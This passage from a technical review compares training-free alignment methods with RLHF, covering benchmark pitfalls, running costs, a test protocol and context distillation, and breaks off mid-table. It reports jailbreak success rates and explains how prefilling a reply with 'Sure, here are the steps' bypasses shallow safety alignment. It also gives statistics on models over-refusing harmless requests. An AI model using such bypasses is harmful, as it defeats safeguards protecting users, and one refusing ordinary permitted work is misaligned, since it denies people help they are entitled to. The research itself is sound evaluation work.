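The MMLU results can't show whether an intervention made Llama 2 7B less knowledgeable, because the untouched model scored 23.7% and guessing among the four options gives about 25%. Llama 2 7B also scored exactly 22.0% with the safety prompt, with SAGE and with goal prioritisation, and Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 22.0% with SAGE and with goal prioritisation. The simplest explanation is that the models chose the same letter every time, which would mean that the prompts had disrupted the answer format and that these scores are a poor measure of what the models know.

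Ding and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 75% for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, against 45.4% in the later study. In their tests, SAGE lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score only from 72% to 71%. Like the later study, though, they found a large loss with goal prioritisation, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 75% to 51%. Some prompts seem to reduce ability, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the researchers ask the questions.

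Multiple-choice tests can also miss a complete breakdown. Spectral editing for truthfulness left Llama 3.1 70B with the minimum MT-Bench score of 1.00 and no refusals at all. Its multiple-choice results hardly changed:

| Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 41.1% | 94.8% | 63.8% | 8.95 |
| Spectral editing, truthfulness | 40.9% | 95.1% | 61.7% | 1.00 |
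| Spectral editing, bias | 42.6% | 90.8% | 72.2% | 1.81 |

A team that relied on the first three columns could have released a model unable to write a usable answer. With the bias edit, the team might even have advertised an improvement in general knowledge.

MMLU scores may also miss damage from contrastive activation addition. Three of the four models had the same MMLU score with and without steering, to three decimal places, even where their written answers had become much worse. Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score dropped from 8.18 to 1.74 with the sycophancy vector. The method adds its vector only after the user's prompt, but a single-letter answer may depend entirely on activations computed before that point, in which case the MMLU test didn't measure the effect of steering. Panickssery and colleagues, however, did find MMLU losses in their own tests.

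The BBQ figures also need care because they give overall accuracy, which can fall when a model relies more on stereotypes or when it misreads the question. Yang and colleagues calculated BBQ's separate bias scores, one for questions whose text gives the answer and one for questions whose text leaves it open. The 34-point loss with goal prioritisation on Llama 3.1 8B is a serious side effect, but nobody can tell how much of it is bias without those scores.

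### Does the published advice fit the results?

Si and colleagues advise teams to first check how much access they have to the model, since with a closed model they can change only the prompt. They also advise using prompts against unsafe output. Both recommendations are sensible. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 58% to 5.5% or less.

Their recommendation of internal methods for truthfulness and bias has much less support. ROSE, a decoding method, produced the largest gain on TruthfulQA for each of the four models. The table compares it with the internal methods aimed at truthfulness.

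| Change in TruthfulQA, in points | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | +7.4 | +3.3 | +14.1 | +12.0 |
| Activation addition, sycophancy | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Spectral editing, truthfulness | −0.4 | +1.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The sycophancy vector also lowered every model's MT-Bench score by at least 2.5 points. For bias, the study's best result was a gain of 2.6 points on BBQ, a multiple-choice test, from spectral editing on Mistral 7B. That small gain hardly makes up for the losses from the same edit, which lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.18 to 5.07 and its refusals of harmful requests from 67.5% to 51%.

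The paper says that output-level methods, which work during decoding, give modest but consistent safety gains. This fits DoLa's upper-layer setting better than ROSE, which made both Llama 3.1 models refuse harmful requests less often, by 18 points on the larger one. The paper also says that only DoLa can improve MMLU, but spectral editing for bias raised MMLU scores on three models. It was probably right not to count this as a real improvement, since the two Llama models could barely write afterwards and Mistral 7B's answers were much worse, but that means MMLU wasn't measuring what it was meant to.

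Si and colleagues carried over much the same spectral editing settings from one model to another, although they warn that the method needs tuning for each model. Their results show that an edit can fail when a team copies settings from a paper, but a well-tuned edit might still work.

### Combining three methods at once

If prompts help with safety and ROSE helps with truthfulness, using them together might give both benefits. Si and colleagues tested eight combinations on Llama 2 7B, each with one prompt method, one version of spectral editing and one decoding method. In the table, higher scores are better for every measure except harmless requests refused, where lower is better.

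| Prompt + spectral editing + decoding | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 98.5% | 31.5% | 46.1% | 6.96 | 40% |
| Safety prompt + truthfulness + ROSE | 98.5% | 36.2% | 42.0% | 5.91 | 37% |
| Safety prompt + bias + ROSE | 85.0% | 35.9% | 47.1% | 1.89 | 42% |
| Safety prompt + truthfulness + DoLa | 100% | 33.7% | 42.9% | 6.20 | 83% |
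| Safety prompt + bias + DoLa | 83.5% | 23.0% | 9.5% | 1.00 | 30% |
| Goal prioritisation + truthfulness + ROSE | 99.5% | 31.3% | 44.7% | 4.71 | 81% |
| Goal prioritisation + bias + ROSE | 69.0% | 27.9% | 47.5% | 1.71 | 61% |
| Intention analysis + truthfulness + ROSE | 100% | 41.4% | 35.8% | 6.34 | 81% |
| Intention analysis + bias + ROSE | 86.5% | 33.2% | 46.8% | 1.23 | 55% |

None of them improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. The three that raised BBQ accuracy gained less than 1.5 points and left the model with an MT-Bench score below 2.

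The researchers call the combination of the safety prompt, truthfulness editing and DoLa "the best overall" and say it causes minimal loss of usefulness. The combination improved four of the study's eleven measures, made six worse and left one unchanged. With it, the model refused all 200 harmful requests, three more than without it, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 40% to 83%.

From these figures, replacing DoLa with ROSE while keeping the same prompt and edit looks like a better choice. That combination gained more on truthfulness and slightly reduced over-refusal, although its written answers scored a little lower. In their practical guidelines, Si and colleagues instead single out intention analysis with truthfulness editing and ROSE. This combination had the best truthfulness score, but with it the model refused 81% of harmless requests and lost ten points on BBQ.

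Watermarking, one of the eleven measures, shows how a side effect can look like a benefit. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens that lets a detector recognise its text later. The signal was strongest, at more than 98%, in three combinations that scored below 2 on MT-Bench, so their text was too poor for the watermark to be of much use.

### Running costs

Si and colleagues measured time and token use on MT-Bench for Llama 2 7B running on one A100 GPU. The last column of this table shows the total time divided by the number of tokens written, which helps separate slower generation from longer answers.

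| Method | Time per answer | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 8.62 s | 86 | 324 | 27 ms |
| Llama 2 safety prompt | 8.45 s | 216 | 300 | 28 ms |
| SAGE | 9.60 s | 273 | 336 | 29 ms |
| Goal prioritisation | 8.16 s | 896 | 240 | 34 ms |
| Intention analysis | 7.94 s | 553 | 258 | 31 ms |
| Activation addition, refusal | 10.77 s | 86 | 403 | 27 ms |
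| Activation addition, sycophancy | 8.00 s | 86 | 301 | 27 ms |
| Spectral editing, truthfulness | 10.20 s | 86 | 341 | 30 ms |
| Spectral editing, bias | 13.06 s | 86 | 463 | 28 ms |
| DoLa, lower layers | 10.36 s | 86 | 235 | 44 ms |
| ROSE | 19.31 s | 410 | 356 | 54 ms |

ROSE doubled the time per token because it runs the model twice. Activation addition didn't slow generation. The refusal vector added two seconds per answer, but only because the model wrote more. DoLa's answers took longer even though they were shorter. On Llama 3.1 8B, DoLa roughly doubled the time per token, from 30 to 62 milliseconds.

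For a team running its own GPU, ROSE would add 10.7 seconds per query, or about 3,000 GPU-hours per million queries. At \$1.75 an hour, the rental price in Raghavendra and colleagues' study, that would cost roughly \$5,200. Serving many users at once would lower the cost.

The cost of goal prioritisation would matter more to a team that pays a provider by the token. The method adds 810 input tokens to each query and saves 83 output tokens. At assumed prices of \$1 per million input tokens and \$4 per million output tokens, a million queries would cost about \$480 more.

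The study defines memory overhead as the increase during generation, which leaves out memory occupied beforehand. By that measure, spectral editing for truthfulness has about the same overhead as using no method, even though its stored matrices take up 2.7 GB before the first token, and 7.4 GB on the 70B model. Peak memory includes these matrices, so it is safer to use for planning.

The mix of requests also affects timing. Ding and colleagues reported that SAGE took 5.6 seconds per request on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 13.1 for self-reminders. Half of their 100 test requests were harmful, and a short refusal takes much less time than a full answer. They also did not report a time for the model without a defence. On MT-Bench's ordinary questions, SAGE made the same model about 10% slower than with no defence.

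### A test protocol

These problems suggest a routine that a small team could run before releasing any intervention:

1. Measure the untouched model with the same version, chat format and decoding settings, then measure it again with a short safety prompt. Compare the baseline with published scores. A result of 45% where another group found 75% needs an explanation before testing goes any further.
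2. Use separate questions for tuning and testing. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using prompts from their main evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look somewhat better than they are.
3. Test safety, truthfulness, bias and privacy, whichever one the intervention is for.
4. Run harmless requests of two kinds, some that sound dangerous and some from ordinary use. Have a person read a sample of the replies, including some that the automatic check counted as refusals and some that it didn't.
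5. Test general ability with written answers as well as multiple-choice questions.
6. Attack the model with the defence switched on, using several types of jailbreak. SAGE held GCG's success rate to 2% on Mistral 7B, but AutoDAN succeeded every time. An attacker who can study the defence may do better than either.
7. Record time, tokens and peak memory on a realistic mix of requests.

The third step is worthwhile even for a narrow change, because side effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steering one behaviour changed an average of about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. On Gemma 3 4B, steering the model to show initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so an arbitrary small disturbance does not explain these effects.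 A team testing a steering vector could also test a random vector of the same size as a control, which takes little extra work.

Side effects also depend on the goal, so good results for one steering vector don't show that another will preserve the model's abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that intervenes only when an activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. The method largely preserved Llama 3.3 70B's abilities when used for compassion, but using it for honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, because activations from ordinary text also fell on the wrong side and the method kept correcting them.

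Ability tests can't replace safety tests either. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, general knowledge scores typically changed by less than 5% even when steering made jailbreaks more successful.

To compare results, a team can express every measure so that higher is better and then calculate the loss, as Yang and colleagues do:

$$\text{loss} = \text{score of untouched model} - \text{score with intervention}$$

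A positive result means that the intervention did damage. Small losses may be chance, and Si and colleagues give no margins of error. When both versions answer the same $n$ prompts, only the prompts with changed results matter. If $b$ got worse and $c$ got better, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

Goal prioritisation made Llama 3.1 8B refuse seven more of 200 harmful requests, a net gain of 3.5 percentage points. If the method added ten refusals and lost three, the standard error would be 1.8 points. The gain would then be just under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not firm evidence of an improvement.

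Before seeing any results, the team should also decide what losses it will accept. If it allows a loss of up to two points on each percentage in the Llama 3.1 8B table and 0.3 on MT-Bench, only three of the eleven interventions pass: spectral editing for truthfulness and the two DoLa settings. None of these gained as much as one point on refusals, TruthfulQA or BBQ. The other eight would fail even without the doubtful MMLU scores, because each lost more than two points on BBQ. A team could reasonably choose looser limits for a model that faces constant attack, knowing what it would lose and gain.

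The same method can have very different effects on different versions of a model. Spectral editing for bias raised BBQ accuracy by two points on Llama 2 7B but lowered it by eleven on Llama 3.1 8B. The plain safety prompt increased refusals of harmless requests by 51 points on the older model and by five on the newer one. A team should therefore keep its test questions and scripts, and rerun them whenever the model, the prompt or the decoding settings change.

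## Testing whether training-free methods can replace RLHF

To show that a training-free method can replace RLHF, researchers need to run the harder experiment described earlier, which compares three versions of one base model: one unmodified, one using the training-free method, and one trained with RLHF. A fourth version trained with SFT alone would separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of imitating example answers.

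One number can then summarise each property:

$$\text{share of RLHF's gain} = \frac{s_{\text{training-free}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{RLHF}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

If the base model scores 40%, the training-free version 55% and the RLHF version 60%, the training-free method has achieved 75% of RLHF's gain. This percentage makes sense only where RLHF raised the score. If RLHF cut truthfulness from 40% to 30% and the training-free method cut it to 32%, the same calculation would give 80%, even though both made the model less truthful.

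Researchers rarely run this test in full. Si and colleagues, for example, tested no base models. Researchers who do start from a base model usually apply the training-free method to it and compare the result with the developer's official chat version, which has also been through SFT and often other training. This comparison tests whether the method can replace all of that training, which is harder than replacing RLHF alone.

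### A comparison that began with an RLHF model

Pan and colleagues claim that training-free methods can match or beat fine-tuning, and they support this with an experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 456 harmful requests from AdvBench, 500 jailbreak attempts from the SafeEdit dataset and 753 harmless questions.

| Method added to Llama 2 7B Chat | Safe on AdvBench | Safe on SafeEdit | Harmless questions refused |
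|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
| SafeDecoding (classed as fine-tuning) | 100.00% | 94.60% | 54.44% |
| URIAL (examples in the prompt) | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS (activation steering) | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM (randomly drops parts of the request) | 100.00% | 98.00% | 36.12% |

SCANS let through only 11 of the 500 attacks and refused six harmless questions, while SafeDecoding let through 27 and refused about 410.

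But every row starts with a model that Meta had already trained with RLHF. The SCANS result is for RLHF plus SCANS, so it supports using the two together. The RLHF model alone stopped only 38% of the attacks, which is why a team might want to add SCANS.

SafeDecoding isn't RLHF either; its developers describe it as "safety-aware decoding". It also refused more than half of the harmless questions, which makes it easy to beat. Pan and colleagues took AdvBench and the harmless questions from the SCANS paper's own evaluation, which may favour SCANS. The harmless questions came from TruthfulQA, but the experiment counted refusal keywords in the replies and didn't check whether the answers were true. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a base model may need fine-tuning before training-free methods work on it.

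### Is alignment mostly a matter of style?

The theoretical case for replacing RLHF rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a few examples in the prompt might teach the format just as well.

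Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training, to produce a model called LIMA. On 300 prompts, crowdworkers rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. In a separate experiment on a 7B model, better answers and more varied prompts improved results, but adding more examples of the same kind may not have. This fits the idea that the examples teach a format rather than new facts.

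LIMA is evidence for small-scale training rather than training-free methods, though, because its developers changed the weights. DaVinci003 also had a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. LIMA was weak on safety, and only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

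For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models' predictions differed most on words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and usually matched on factual details, such as the weight of a chihuahua.

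These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. Suppose the base model matched each token with an independent probability of 77.7%. Its chance of reproducing the first 20 tokens on its own would be $0.777^{20}$, about 0.6%. A rare difference can also matter a great deal. If a user asks for help with poisoning someone, whether the model helps depends almost entirely on whether its answer opens with "I cannot" or "Here".

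### Three examples instead of training

Lin and colleagues used their finding to build URIAL, which gives a base model a system prompt and three fixed examples. Each example answer opens in a friendly way, lists its points in order and ends with a summary. In one example, the question is about torturing a friend who stole money, and the answer explains the ethical problem and suggests better options.

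The URIAL study compared the method with both the base model and the RLHF model, a design close to the full substitution test. GPT-4 graded helpfulness and factuality from 1 to 5 on 800 ordinary prompts, and ChatGPT graded safety on 200 harmful ones.

| Version of Llama 2 | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, simple question template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| 7B base, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
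| 7B base, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.09 | 4.97 |
| 7B Chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| 70B base, simple question template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| 70B base, URIAL with three examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 |
| 70B Chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

With three examples, URIAL achieved 79% of the chat version's safety gain on the 7B model and 99% on the 70B model. Five more examples, one of them about safety, raised the 7B figure to 99% but made the answers slightly less helpful.

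This is impressive for a prompt of 1,011 tokens, but the harmful requests in the safety test were not disguised with jailbreaks. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a third of the SafeEdit attacks still worked with URIAL, even on a model already trained with RLHF. The factuality scores came from GPT-4, and URIAL's examples were written to copy the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have raised the scores. The evidence on over-refusal consists of individual cases, such as Llama 2 70B Chat refusing to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

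In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more models. They used MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10.

| Base model | First question: URIAL | First question: official chat version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
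| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first question, URIAL beat the official version of only two models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which were in Lin and colleagues' original study. It lost on every follow-up question. The gap between URIAL and the official version was much wider for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B, although the two base models scored about the same with URIAL on the first question. Meta had improved its chat training while URIAL still used the same three examples, so a comparison with a 2023 chat model may be a poor guide to how URIAL compares with a later one.

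Part of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings, which always pick the highest-scoring token and penalise repetition. The Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first question with those settings and no examples, and 7.00 with URIAL. The official chat version scored about the same whatever the settings, but the base model's answers got much worse with more random sampling. A team relying on a base model would therefore have to control its decoding settings carefully.

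Better examples closed some of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL achieved 35% of the chat version's gain on first questions and only 5% on follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn conversations and extended the prompt to separate them from the single-turn examples, those shares rose to 48% and 60%. Adding three single-turn examples, chosen by searching for those that gave the best results, raised the first-question share to 77%, but the search used MT-Bench questions, so that figure is probably too high. Adding more randomly chosen examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

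They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. On first questions with Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning was consistently better on follow-ups. So a team with 20 good examples has reason to prompt for a single-question task, but would probably do better to fine-tune for a chatbot that holds conversations.

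Zhao and colleagues' results undermine the claim that URIAL can replace chat training in general. But they didn't test safety, so Lin and colleagues' results on direct harmful requests still stand.

URIAL also adds a 1,011-token prompt to every query. At the price assumed earlier, \$1 per million input tokens, the prompt would cost about \$1,000 per million queries. Caching, which stores the computation for this fixed text, can reduce the cost.

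### Having a base model correct itself

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has a model check and rewrite its own drafts, and this also works on base models. It raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, without making the answers less helpful. The base model could therefore recognise most of its own harmful answers when asked about them.

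The starting score of 82% suggests that this test was much milder than Lin and colleagues' harmful requests, on which base models averaged about 1.5 out of 5. Li, Wei and colleagues found no trade-off between safety and helpfulness in their larger models, which implies that the smaller ones had one. Their main truthfulness result, a 5% improvement, came from Llama 2 13B Chat, which had already been trained with RLHF. The result therefore supports adding RAIN to RLHF but doesn't test whether RAIN can replace it.

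AlignEZ uses a base model to create its own steering data. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, describe the procedure:

1. For each question, the base model describes how a helpful assistant and a harmful one would behave.
2. It answers the question in both roles, which produces a preference pair with no human label.
3. AlignEZ discards pairs whose two answers are too similar.
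4. It finds the main directions in which the activations for the two sets of answers differ, using singular value decomposition as ProFS does.
5. While the model answers a new question, AlignEZ edits its activations in five layers.

For each direction $\theta$, the edit is:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + \alpha\,\sigma(\langle \hat{x}, \theta \rangle)\,\theta$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the activation and $\langle \hat{x}, \theta \rangle$ measures how far it points along $\theta$. To remove harm, $\alpha$ is −1 and $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero. With a harmful direction of (1, 0), an activation of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), while (−1, 2) stays the same. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the edit removes only as much of the harmful direction as the activation contains.

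Adila and colleagues tested AlignEZ on four base models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and four kinds of task. GPT-4 compared the edited models' answers with the originals. The edited models' wins minus losses averaged 7.2% of comparisons, and the difference was positive for 14 of the 16 pairs of model and task. Contrastive activation addition, which used human preference data, averaged 7.4% but was positive for only nine pairs. AlignEZ was therefore more dependable, and it needed no human labels.

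Safety improved least, with an average net gain of only 3% on harmful requests, compared with about 11% for mathematics and coding. The 1B model got slightly worse on harmful requests, while the 8B model gained 9.2%. The quality of the data each model made for itself may explain part of the difference between these two. A separate reward model scored the "helpful" answer to a harmful request higher in 56% of the 1B model's pairs, barely better than chance, and in 72% of the 8B model's. Model size doesn't fully explain the results, since the 12B model gained only 1%.

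One of their experiments does include an RLHF model. They edited the Llama 3.2 3B base model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once, and report that it beat the official instruction-tuned version, which they had prompted for the same qualities. Reward models did all the scoring, on 300 prompts, so human judges still need to confirm the result.

An earlier version of the work, *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), reports more modest results. Across six datasets, AlignEZ closed an average of 31.6% of the gap between base and tuned models. The later paper makes a better case for using AlignEZ to reduce training data than for using it to replace training. A Mistral 7B model trained with DPO on 1% of a preference dataset and then edited with AlignEZ matched one trained on 25%.

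### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Safety training seems to change mainly how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measures how far a safety-trained model differs from its base at each position $t$ in an answer:

$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

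The term $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. For both Llama and Gemma models, $D_t$ was much larger in the first few tokens than later. The paper also shows that a model with no safety training gives fewer harmful answers if someone starts its reply with a refusal such as "I cannot", because it learned in pretraining that instructions don't usually follow a refusal.

This strengthens the case for replacing RLHF with training-free methods. If much of the safety benefit comes from choosing the right opening for a response, a prompt may be able to produce that opening without changing any weights. This is consistent with URIAL's large safety gains from only a few examples.

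It also reveals a weakness that both approaches may share. Suppose safety training raises the chance of a refusal from 10% to 99%. An attacker who can write the start of the model's reply can begin it with "Sure, here are the steps". The model then has no chance to open with a refusal, and its next-token probabilities from that point on are close to those of the base model. A prompt that works by encouraging refusals could fail in the same way. So even if a training-free method matches RLHF's safety score on ordinary requests, both may offer fairly shallow protection.

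Safety training can change more than the opening of a model's response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the user's intention and decide how to respond before it answers. The model differed from its base model throughout this deliberation, not just in a short opening. This measurement shows where training changed the model's behaviour, but not how many attacks the model would stop. Even so, a training-free method that matches ordinary safety training may still fall short of newer training designed to change more than the opening.

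### Reasoning models and agents

The hypothesis about style looks weaker for models that work through long problems. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. Lin and colleagues themselves say that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and acting as interactive agents.

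Adila and colleagues tried AlignEZ on two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and raised mathematics scores by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Those models had already been trained to reason, so this is another small improvement on top of training.

Agents are a harder case because they take many actions after their first few words. An agent might agree to a harmless task, then find a customer's private records halfway through and have to decide whether to copy them. A good opening gives little protection at that point. URIAL scored poorly on MT-Bench's follow-up questions, which suggests its examples may not guide an agent through a long task, although MT-Bench doesn't test whether an agent acts safely.

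### How far the evidence supports substitution

| Property | Closest evidence | Can a training-free method replace RLHF? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing direct harmful requests | URIAL nearly matched Llama 2 Chat at 7B and 70B | Probably, against chat models of that period |
| Resisting jailbreaks | SCANS and RA-LLM worked well on an RLHF model | Unknown, because the test had no base model |
| Avoiding toxic language | ProFS beat DPO on a 355-million-weight GPT-2 with up to 1,000 pairs | Perhaps, when preference data is scarce |
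| Truthfulness | URIAL scored close to or above Llama 2 Chat in GPT-4's opinion | Partly, but the test had no answer key |
| Avoiding over-refusal | Individual examples from URIAL | Too little evidence |
| Bias and privacy | No comparison with RLHF in the base-model studies above | Unknown |
| Helpfulness in conversation | URIAL lost every follow-up on MT-Bench | No, for URIAL |

DoLa and inference-time intervention also made LLaMA base models more truthful on TruthfulQA, which does have an answer key, but the results described earlier didn't include an RLHF version of the same model. Since generic RLHF can reduce truthfulness, a training-free method may have its best chance of outperforming RLHF on this property. A direct test on a 7B model would take fairly little compute.

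Larger base models generally seem easier to steer without training. URIAL with three examples was safer at 70B than at 7B, RAIN's trade-off disappeared in larger models, and AlignEZ failed on harmful requests only at 1B. But size alone isn't enough. With URIAL, GPT-4's base model, among the strongest of its time, still scored four points lower than the finished GPT-4 on follow-up questions.

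## Choosing and combining the two

Most teams start with a chat model that someone else trained. They can train it further, add a training-free method, or do both. Cost is only part of the decision, because a method is useful only if the team has the access it requires and it fixes the fault.

### Five checks, in order

1. Check what access the team has. With a closed model, it can change the input and check the output, and it can train the model only if the provider offers fine-tuning. Steering and most decoding methods need open weights.
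2. Find out which property fails. A prompt is a sensible first attempt against harmful requests and jailbreaks. For truthfulness, contrastive decoding made the largest gains in Si and colleagues' tests. None of the methods they tested improved bias without serious side effects, so targeted training is the better bet there, although the evidence for it is also thin.
3. Set a deadline. A team can write a prompt and run basic tests in a day. The labelling contract that Lambert describes takes six weeks to deliver, and training comes after that.
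4. Estimate the number of queries, because the team pays for training once but for a longer prompt every time.
5. Estimate how often the model will change. A new version may need new preference pairs, and any prompt or steering vector needs testing again.

The selection guidelines from Si and colleagues don't cover deadlines, total traffic or new versions, which can easily change the answer.

Steering may work better than expected after some model changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* applied an honesty direction from a trusted model to a version of that model that later fine-tuning had made less honest. The honesty score rose from 46.2% to 79.4%. The two versions were closely related, so this doesn't show that a direction from one model would work on an entirely new one.

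### When training becomes cheaper

The break-even point is the number of queries at which the two approaches cost the same:

$$N^* = \frac{F_{\text{training}} - F_{\text{training-free}}}{c_{\text{training-free}} - c_{\text{training}}}$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost of each approach and $c$ is the extra cost it adds to each query. In the simplest case, the prompt costs nothing to set up and the trained model costs nothing extra to run.

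Goal prioritisation, the prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness, adds 810 input tokens to each query. At an assumed \$2 per million input tokens, that comes to \$0.00162. If the alternative is \$500,000 of preference labels, then:

$$N^* = \frac{500{,}000}{810 \times 0.000002} \approx 309\text{ million queries}$$

The prompt is cheaper up to that point. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

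| Scenario | Fixed cost of training | Extra running cost per million queries | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 extra tokens at full price | \$500,000 | \$1,620 | 309 million |
| Prompt caching, at an assumed 90% discount | \$500,000 | \$162 | 3.1 billion |
| Full price, with answers 83 tokens shorter | \$500,000 | \$956 | 523 million |
| Caching and shorter answers | \$500,000 | Saves \$502 | None |
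| ROSE, which doubles decoding time | \$500,000 | \$5,200 | 96 million |
| New labels for each of four model versions | \$2,000,000 | \$1,620 | 1.2 billion |
| AI labels, including staff and computing | \$258,000 | \$1,620 | 159 million |

The rows with shorter answers assume output tokens cost \$8 per million and use the 83-token reduction that Si and colleagues measured on Llama 2 7B. If the prompt is also cached, it saves money on every query, so training never becomes the cheaper option. But the same prompt doubled that model's refusals of harmless requests and lowered its score for written answers, so users may have wanted some of the missing text.

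The ROSE row uses the GPU cost calculated earlier for processing one query at a time, so serving many users at once would raise the break-even point.

The more often a team retrains its model, the less time it has to recover the cost of each set of labels. If it replaces the model every three months and buys new labels each time, it needs about 3.4 million queries a day for training to cost less than the full-price prompt.

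These figures hold only if the prompt and the training work equally well, which the team has to test first. Suppose training would prevent ten more harmful answers per million queries than the prompt, and each harmful answer costs \$500 in complaints and staff time. Choosing the prompt would then cost another \$5,000 per million queries, about three times the price of its tokens. The break-even point would fall from 309 million queries to about 76 million.

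### Holding a new risk until retraining

If users discover a new jailbreak, a team can add a rule to the prompt or put a filter in front of the model while preparing a better fix. The temporary measure can also produce records for training. According to *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), some filters record a risk score, the policy they applied and how they reached each decision. Si and colleagues suggest turning good refusals, with their reasons, into labelled examples for fine-tuning.

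The team needs to check the records first, because if the filter blocked harmless questions, retraining on those records would teach the model to refuse them. After retraining, the team should also remove the temporary rule and test whether the model still behaves well. If it never removes old rules, they will accumulate, and Si and colleagues' combination tests suggest that the rules' side effects can too.

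### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. OpenAI's deliberative alignment does something similar by removing the safety policy from the training prompts. Developers pay for training once instead of paying to process the instructions on every query.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the model being trained, called the student, answer questions without the prompt. A teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, reads the prompt and the student's answer. At each position, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's:

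$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The prompt is $c$, the question is $x$ and the student's answer is $y$. Suppose the next token must be "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives "Sorry" a 90% chance because it has the safety prompt in its context, while the student gives it 30%. The divergence is about 1.03 nats, and it falls to zero when the student also reaches 90%.

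Older versions of context distillation train the student on the teacher's answers, so the student gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Ye and colleagues avoid this by training the student on its own answers.

The method was tested with a medical prompt and a safety prompt, using 500 questions for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Older distillation | Ye and colleagues' method |
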